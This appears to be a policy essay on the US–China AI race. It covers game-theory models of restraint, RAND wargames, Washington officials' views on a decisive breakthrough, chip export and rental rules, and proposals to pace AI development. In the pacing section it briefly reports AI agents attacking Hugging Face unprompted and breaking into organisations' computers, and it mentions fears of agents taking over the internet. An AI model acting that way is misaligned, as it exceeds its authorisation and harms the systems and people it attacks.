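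With *A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 10, accelerating adds 16 to a country's expected payoff and subtracts 10. If second place is worth 60 instead, accelerating adds only 8 and still subtracts 10. The table shows each country's expected payoff in both cases.

| | Second place worth 20 | Second place worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 80 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 78 for that country, 62 for the other |
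| Both accelerate | 50 each | 70 each |

The first case is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries accelerate and end up with 50 when they could have had 60. Abraham and colleagues call the second case a coordination game. It has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, so restraint can last.

The second case still requires a lot of trust. A country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because it will bear the cost anyway. Holding back is better only if the chance that its rival also holds back exceeds the gain divided by the cost, which here is 8/10. Each government would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that the other will hold back, compared with 11 per cent in Katzke and Futerman's example. Escaping the prisoner's dilemma may therefore achieve little unless the countries can check on each other.

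This result depends on the assumption that two reckless countries are no more dangerous than one. If *c* rose to 20 when both accelerated, each would get 60 in the second case. A country facing an accelerating rival would then do better to hold back and get 62. Holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did, so neither country would need to trust the other. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that such a change would alter the game.

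The evidence on how fast followers catch up helps to estimate *B*. If the second country can copy AGI within months and use it almost as well, *B* is close to *A* and there is little reason to take risks. If the winner could dominate the loser, *B* might be far below zero, although Abraham and colleagues assume that it is positive. If *B* were −100, accelerating would gain 40 in this example. People can therefore agree about the dangers of racing but recommend opposite policies because they disagree about whether a breakthrough would be decisive.

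### Restraint over many rounds

In practice countries can change pace as they go. Abraham and colleagues therefore also let the countries play round after round until AGI arrives. They use *p* for the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. In each round without AGI, both countries earn something from ordinary progress:

- *C* each if both hold back
- *D* each if both accelerate
- *F* for a country that accelerates alone, and *E* for the other

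These interim payoffs are the formal counterpart of the milestones in a staged race.

Suppose first that each country chooses one pace and sticks to it. Restraint is stable if

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

In the example where second place is worth 20, the second bracket is 16 − 10, or 6. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, *C* must exceed *F* by more than 6. If the chance is 10 per cent, *C* only has to exceed *F* by more than about 0.67, because the countries expect to collect the interim payoffs many times before AGI arrives.

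But *C* still has to be larger than *F*, so a country must earn more in the meantime if both countries hold back than if it accelerates alone. This seems doubtful for AI, since being slightly ahead has been worth a lot of money.

Restraint is easier if a country can respond to cheating. Abraham and colleagues consider an agreement under which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. The cheat gets a head start for only one round, but it is certain to suffer the loss from a reckless race because that race continues until AGI arrives. Leaving interim payoffs aside, the expected gain from cheating in the same example is 16 times the chance that AGI arrives in that round, and the loss is 10, so cheating is worthwhile only if that chance is above 62.5 per cent.

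Interim payoffs can strengthen the agreement. Suppose *C* is 5, *D* is 4 and *F* is 8, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. On average, a country that cheats gains 1.6 from its better chance at AGI and 2.7 from earning 8 instead of 5 for one round. It loses 10 from the added danger and 8.1 from the later rounds, in which both countries earn 4 instead of 5.

A round in this model is the time a country takes to notice cheating and respond. If a country could hide an accelerated programme for two years, a round would last two years, and the chance of AGI arriving within it might be high. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need reliable ways to verify each other's restraint. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because knowing that a rival has kept its promise is different from knowing how capable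 it is. In practice, though, inspectors would probably learn about both.

Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI the same in every round, but admit it may change. If the chance rises as AI improves, restraint could hold for years and then collapse when AGI looked close, which is when it would matter most. A fixed deadline would be worse. If everyone knew which round was the last, nobody would hold back in it, so nobody would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start.

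The model also leaves out how a lead can grow, since accelerating in one round doesn't improve a country's odds in the next. It leaves out sabotage, and it assumes that each government sets its companies' pace, which isn't true of the United States today.

### How officials might respond

Models can show what follows from an assumed value of second place, but not its actual value or what real leaders believe about it. Exercises with people can at least show how the participants argue about it.

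*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Someone played the national security adviser, and the participants had to recommend a course of action to the president. They first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for direct government support, claiming it had already reached AGI.

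Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage urged a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who stressed safety were willing to trade some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

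This fits Abraham and colleagues' model fairly well. The participants in effect disagreed about *B* and *c*, and their recommendations differed as the model would predict. They also recognised that they were guessing. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage, and they had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were believable.

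They often agreed on more practical help for American companies, such as investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. A government could do most of this without deciding whether the race had a finish line, though some of it would still count as accelerating, in Abraham and colleagues' terms, if it came at the expense of safety.

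The exercises are weak evidence about cause and effect. Participants weren't randomly assigned their beliefs, so those who already favoured a hard line on China may have been readier to believe in a first-mover advantage. The scenario may also have encouraged them to think of AGI as a single prize, since it gave China a deadline and the American company a threshold to cross. Six discussions can't show how officials would act in a real crisis, when a wrong recommendation could start a war.

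## Who fears a decisive breakthrough in Washington, and who does not

The players in RAND's exercise had to judge whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage before they could advise the president. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin suggests that Washington has already decided that it would. He describes Washington's strategy as resting on the belief that "whoever crosses the finish line first wins a permanent strategic advantage".

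Some of President Biden's advisers feared a decisive breakthrough. President Trump talks as if AI will have a single winner, but several of the officials who shaped his AI policy doubt that a sudden breakthrough is coming and mainly want the rest of the world to use American technology. A few politicians on the left of Congress now speak most plainly about a decisive breakthrough, and they worry more about losing control to AI than about losing to China.

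### How the idea reached the government

The alarm began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS then described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. Booz Allen, which had services to sell, was one of the first organisations to make the comparison, years before it appeared in the Action Plan.

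In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. A government could want both just to avoid falling behind, without believing that any breakthrough would decide the race.

The idea of a decisive moment came largely from Silicon Valley and from researchers who studied extreme risks. In the letter quoted by the Lowy Institute, Dan Wang says that Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense to him once he learned the term "decisive strategic advantage". People at parties there told him not to worry about manufacturing or climate change, because AI would solve them. Jason Matheny brought some of this thinking to Washington. He researched existential risk at Bostrom's Oxford institute,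 then worked for Schmidt's commission and in Biden's White House, and went on to run RAND.

Matheny was one of several people behind the Biden administration's October 2022 restrictions on chip exports to China. Transformer reports that concern about AGI was part of the motive. That may be true of some of those involved, but the government's stated reason was Chinese military use. Many senior officials began to worry about AGI only after ChatGPT appeared, a month after the restrictions.

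Three beliefs became popular in Washington: AGI would come soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. These are separate claims, since AGI could arrive next year and still spread to everyone within months. Anyone who accepted all three had a strong reason to do almost anything to stop China from getting it first. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that "every background conversation" they had with Biden's top officials came back to China.

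Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, put the case more mildly after he left office. He told the New York Times in March 2025 that he expected extremely capable AI within a few years and that staying ahead was fundamental to national security. He quoted Kennedy's 1962 speech about the Moon, in which Kennedy argued that only a pre-eminent United States could help decide whether space became "a sea of peace or a new terrifying theater of war". This is an argument for having influence over rules that others also help set, and it doesn't depend on the race having an end.

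The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the clearest official statement of the single-prize view. In the first recommendation of its November 2024 report, it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. In its next annual report, in November 2025, the commission proposed a different national goal, for quantum computing by 2030.

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said R1 showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies. Supporters of export controls could answer that a close race was a reason to keep chips away from China.

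Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and describes a race for global technology dominance. But it tells the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data and supercomputers so that AI can speed up research. If China built a similar system a year later, American scientists would still benefit from theirs.

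### What officials and legislators mean by winning

Hardly anyone in Washington objects to the United States being ahead in AI. The table groups people by what they think being first would lead to.

| Who | What being first would bring | Do they expect one decisive moment? |
|---|---|---|
| The US-China commission in 2024 | AGI before China has it | Yes |
| Biden's advisers | Lasting dominance, or influence over how others use AI | Some did |
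| Trump | "Winning", which he leaves undefined | He sounds as if he does, but talks of keeping a lead |
| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | A better chance of dealing with the risks | Unclear |
| David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan | A world that runs on American technology | No |
| Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks | Superpower status, in the right hands | Unclear |
| Representative Yassamin Ansari | Possibly the loss of human control | Yes, but AI could be the winner |

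Trump made his best-known remark on the subject when asked about slowing down. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to give safety measures time to catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed. The next day, in Ireland, Trump said that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He repeated the point on the flight home. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство* (2026) that on 29 September he said there would be only a winner and a loser, and no second place.

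Taken literally, this describes a single-prize race. But Trump didn't say what the winner would get, or how anyone would know the race was over. Also on 29 September, he told technology executives that America had "a very big lead" and would keep it, which implies that the contest continues. The White House had described the aim of his June order in similar terms, as making sure that the country "remains the global leader in AI innovation" (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)).

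Trump's favourite comparisons suggest the same. He says AI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. Britain led the Industrial Revolution, but the United States later overtook it. When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, he may mean only that AI is extremely important and that he doesn't want to slow down. Refusing to slow down would still need an argument, since the leader loses less by slowing down if its followers depend on it. An essay in Lawfare, an American journal on law and security, claims that when the leader in AI speeds up, its rivals often catch up sooner, because they learn from its discoveries.

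Clayton has used language almost as strong. In October Trump put him in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The rest of his statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, is more careful. He said coming second would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries, while coming first "will better enable us to address those risks". He is describing a first-mover advantage, which could be large without being permanent. Clayton also said the president wanted the country to "stay the leaders in superintelligence", according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. He spent most of his career in corporate law and financial regulation, and may only have been repeating Trump's instructions.

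Sacks has argued against the idea of a decisive moment. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the leading models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking each other, whereas people who expected a rapid takeoff had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave all others behind. For him, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He used the need to win the race to justify selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Someone who expected AGI to decide the race would worry about where those chips ended up.

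Sacks still worries about China because he fears that customers will get locked in to Chinese chips and models. If they can switch easily, he has less reason for urgency too.

Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The frequent changes of lead support Sacks, but Krishnan's claim was premature. Both men were speaking before METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

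Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Action Plan as a White House adviser, doesn't like the word "race", although the plan begins by declaring one. In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* he writes that the space race had a clear objective, landing people on the Moon, while nobody knows where AI is heading. He compares America and China to ships on the open sea, sailing towards a place they can barely imagine.

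Republicans in Congress mostly talk about America's lead over China. In June 2026 Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Banks spoke about export controls at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Quaggin (2026), in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, reports that Mast said AI could "create superpowers" and compared it to the spider whose bite turned Peter Parker into Spider-Man. The image suits a decisive breakthrough, because the change was sudden and the spider bit only one person. But the two men's practical worry was that China was gradually eroding America's lead. Banks called the contest a moral race as well as an economic and military one, and said the country must not lose it.

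Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wants "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but also wants America to keep its edge. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, seems less worried about runaway AI. In June he said the "biggest risk" was China getting ahead, and in October he dismissed AI leaders' warnings about human survival as alarmist.

Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, has the opposite priorities. In November she called on Congress to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence", and said this couldn't wait until 2027, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. She was sharing an essay by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer. In it, Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable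 than they are.

Ansari and the commission that wanted a Manhattan Project both take a decisive breakthrough seriously, but they disagree about whether the country that made it would control the result. The commission's proposal makes sense only if America would keep control of its AGI. The bills that Sanders and Casar introduced in September are based on the same reasoning as Ansari's call.

### One name for two technologies

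The administration has made these positions harder to tell apart by calling all AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. Trump proposed the name to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September because he thought "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk. Under his order, issued a week later, federal agencies must use the new term and "will not acknowledge" the old one in any applicable setting, Business Today reported.

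VOA's report on Trump's November visit to China illustrates the confusion. The report itself uses "SI" to mean AI. It quotes Ansari's call to ban artificial superintelligence and then Trump's promise to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, so a reader could easily think they were arguing about the same thing. In principle, a government could ban the artificial superintelligence Ansari fears and still promote almost everything Trump calls SI.

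The name also makes weak claims sound enormous. The Daily Jagran quotes Trump boasting in November that "Americans invented SI". This is arguable if SI means AI, but false if it means superintelligence in the older sense. An intelligence officer who wanted to warn the president that China was close to building a superintelligence would now need another word for it.

The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI and assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the definition of AI in existing law. If Congress adopted the broad meaning, anyone drafting a ban on SI in the narrow sense would have to describe it very carefully. Foreign governments don't have to adopt Washington's terminology. In September Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

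### Who gains from the story

Transformer's investigation argues that technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it served them. It draws on a paper that its author wrote with the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. The paper traces how companies used the idea to seek export controls, military contracts and looser regulation.

In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The following year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over his company's handling of personal data. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.

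Companies that sell to the military made similar arguments. Wang, who then ran Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Palantir, whose head said that either America or its adversaries would "own AI", won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in which he told Trump that America "must win the AI war".

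Companies have also used the story against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which claimed that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and brought it into every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules on training data. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, said it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to anything can get it done.

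Several of the officials listening had worked for or invested in such companies. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI, and David Sacks an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. These ties could have influenced policy without anyone acting dishonestly, because people tend to believe what their colleagues believe.

All this is good evidence that companies used the race to get what they wanted, but weaker evidence that they caused Washington's fear of China. That fear also had public sources, including China's 2017 plan and DeepSeek's progress to near the American frontier. The companies also disagreed on policy, and each describes a race in which its own product should prosper. Anthropic, which sells access to models, wants strict limits on chip exports and warns of a threshold that America must reach first. Nvidia, which sells chips,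 says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

Some advocates of the opposite view have interests too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded RAND and placed fellows in Congress and federal agencies through another programme. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, and soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, energy and data centres. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

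People who profit from a fear can still be right about the danger, and the way to check is to look at what China is doing. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the Chinese government says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Its main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

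This is strong evidence against Altman's claim that China had an AGI Manhattan Project in 2017. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, and a secret programme might not appear in a published plan.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", because people who believe in the race may bring it about. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference when Kratsios, David Sacks and Rubio published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who argued for safety measures. This is one anecdote, but it fits the models in which each country holds back only if it expects the other to do the same.

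### Self-policing and the task force

A government's actions can be better evidence of its beliefs than its slogans are. On 29 September the leaders of six large American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising stronger internal controls and outside safety audits. The administration left them to police themselves. Bessent explained that people at the laboratories "have to accept responsibility".

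If Trump's advisers thought that one of these companies was about to get the power to disarm China, they would probably want much more control over it. But the accord is ambiguous evidence. Officials who feared a decisive Chinese breakthrough above all else might avoid binding rules because they could slow their own side down.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's three deputies are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The members include Vice President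 JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent. David Sacks, who doubts a rapid takeoff, takes part from outside the government.

The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The deadline is therefore the beginning of February 2027, though the work can be extended. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the government would still rely mainly on industry to manage risks. The task force will also review how the government hears about hacks and other AI incidents, and suggest improvements that need no new powers.

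These are sensible things to study after a year in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. But they leave out whether the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage, the question that the players in RAND's exercise most wanted answered. Without an answer, "being first" could justify almost any policy. Clayton runs the intelligence agencies, so he is better placed than most people to find out how close China is and whether a lead would last.

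That question didn't decide the midterm elections on 3 November either. The Associated Press described AI as a major election-year issue, but the voters it reported on were angry about data centres that took farmland and water and raised electricity bills. Candidates from both parties distanced themselves from data centres, which Trump kept supporting. Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on safety, children and jobs.

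The race with China mattered more to campaign donors. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had launched Leading the Future, a fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. It opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Voters could share that aim and still object to a data centre near their homes.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

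Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. After the first, in Beijing in May, Trump said that Xi saw the two countries as the only serious competitors. "The two countries are fighting for it," he told reporters, adding that he and Xi had also talked about safeguards (Guldogan 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*). This is Trump's own account of the conversation.

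Xi came to Washington in September. In public he said that both countries had a duty to keep AI "under human control" and should avoid a zero-sum contest, as Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reported. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. This would be useful if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power station and Beijing had to decide within hours whether it was an attack. But about a week later, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump was resisting calls for broader cooperation.

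When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the details of the channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent security risks. Trump told the summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also promised to block "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

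Their one new understanding was about military AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported Bessent as saying they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This covers far more than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government put the new understanding in a written statement, and Bessent said that America would go on restricting sales of advanced chips.

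Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders under pressure may come to rely on its recommendations unless someone defines in advance which decisions must stay with people. An officer who has thirty seconds to approve a target is technically involved in the decision, but has far less time to think than one who has a day.

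A clear rule would make an accidental war less likely, but it wouldn't stop either country from seeking a decisive advantage, because a president with that advantage could still order an attack himself.

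## Chips, slowing down and hedging: what each view implies for policy

Bessent's department had just helped write a new export rule when he said in Shenzhen that America would keep restricting chip sales. People who expect a decisive breakthrough and people who expect a long contest tend to give different advice on chips, on whether America can risk slowing its AI development, and on what a government should do if it can't tell which kind of race it is in.

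### Withholding chips or selling them

People who want to keep advanced chips from China are trying to lock in a lead. A guest on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* recalls the theory behind the first controls: AI would improve exponentially, computing power would drive the improvement, and the United States dominated the supply of chips. If that is right, a one-year delay could leave China with much weaker AI. The theory suits a race for a single prize, but a delay can also be useful in a long contest.

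People who want to sell the chips want market lock-in. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for selling to China so that its developers would keep using American technology. If Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will learn to use Huawei's, and Huawei will have more money to improve them and sell them abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

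This kind of lock-in takes years to develop, so the case for selling depends on a long contest. If AGI decided the race in three years, it wouldn't matter whose chips Chinese developers preferred in ten, and the chips sold in the meantime would have helped the rival. Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough should therefore oppose almost any sale. 80,000 Hours points out that David Sacks called America "only six to nine months ahead of China", so that "every month counts", while he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Sacks doesn't expect a sudden takeoff, which makes his position on chips easier to understand but makes it less clear why every month should count.

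The case for selling is also weaker while chips are scarce. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand in 2026 or 2027. A chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China will go to another buyer, probably an American one, so withholding chips costs Nvidia little as long as demand exceeds supply.

### What happened to the H200

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip that is now two generations behind the company's best. The rules that followed in January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers did, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test them, and the US government charged a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department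 Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

But few chips arrived, mainly because the Chinese government didn't want them. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries. Each company seems to have had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several large Chinese companies had about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI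 Chips To China*).

On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of H200-family chips in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping any. Colette Kress, its interim head, didn't explain why (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

The Chinese government foresaw the lock-in and chose to protect its own chipmakers, even though its AI companies badly needed American chips. This is a serious problem for the plan to tie China to American technology. The plan may work better in countries that have no chip industry to protect. China's decision also weakens a common objection to export controls, that they give Huawei a protected market at home, because Beijing was already protecting that market.

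### Closing the rental market

Chinese companies get more American computing power by renting chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, than by buying or smuggling them, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a trained model.

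National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether the ban covered renting out the chips. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), now claims that the ban always did.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips provide (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). The same limit applies to chips a data centre already has, if the owner later rents them to Chinese customers. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,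 Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, but American companies building there can avoid this by reporting what they do (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

The 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong would be about 800 times the limit, so a government that had licensed huge sales to Chinese companies was now restricting quite small rentals. This may be because the rented chips can be Nvidia's newest, or because the officials disagreed. In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

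The press release commits the government both to spreading American technology around the world and to guarding it. These aims can be compatible. If a Malaysian data centre keeps its American chips but replaces its Chinese tenants with local ones, America gains a dependent customer and China loses computing power. But if the owner can't find other tenants, it will have less reason to buy American chips. The rule's effectiveness will also depend heavily on whether data centres check who really owns their customers. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent after Malaysia began to require export permits, which gives some reason for optimism, although some of those servers may have reached China by another route.

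### Slowing down by as much as the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown he proposed in September. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it helps to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worries that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Under the pacing he proposes, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

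He suggests three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside inspectors much the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

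Amodei acknowledges a limit to the second step. If democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, with strict chip controls and measures against distillation and theft. He wants to deny China chips partly so that America can be more cautious.

If America slows down while China keeps going at the same pace, the extra time developers gain for safety work before China catches up can't exceed America's lead. Suppose that America is seven months ahead and halves its speed. It loses half a month of its lead every month, so China catches up after 14 months. By then American AI has made progress that would have taken seven months at the old speed, so developers have gained seven extra months. If America stopped completely, China would catch up after seven months, and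 developers would again have gained seven.

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities. By most public measurements, America's lead over China is too short to provide that much time. The lead would have to be about as long as the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to lock in by 2028.

In a single-prize race, China might win the prize during even a month in the lead, so America could slow down only while it stayed ahead. In a staged race, America could fall behind for a while and still win the next stage, as it did in space. A government that held this view could slow down for longer if it thought the extra safety was worth losing a few milestones.

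Ordinary safety rules would affect the race much less than pacing would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, starting from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. Competition with China is therefore a much weaker argument against safety tests than against a long pause.

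### How much time safety needs

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes laws that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks America's lead gives it far too little time to make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that this would take many years of slower progress, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show Beijing that America was serious, and then negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he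 would have America resume research, but go as slowly as it could without losing. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. As part of a deal, Lifland's group would give up the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

The choice between these two plans depends on how much time safety work needs, which nobody knows. A long lead might be enough if the work takes a year, but no plausible lead would be enough if it takes ten, and chip controls could provide only a small part of that time.

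An agreement to slow AI down would need a way to check how fast it is progressing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares Amodei's idea with the arms control treaties of the 1970s, which limited missiles that satellites could count. Satellites can't measure how fast an AI is improving. Inspectors inside the companies might be able to, but China would have to let them in too.

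The article also describes a model of the race, from the Catholic University of Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. In the model, the follower's own fear of a catastrophe, rather than a shortage of chips, stops the sprint. If that is right, sharing evidence of dangerous behaviour with Beijing might do more than Amodei's essay suggests. But Chinese officials may not trust warnings from a country that is also trying to hold them back. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's essay as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

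### Whether any lead would feel large enough

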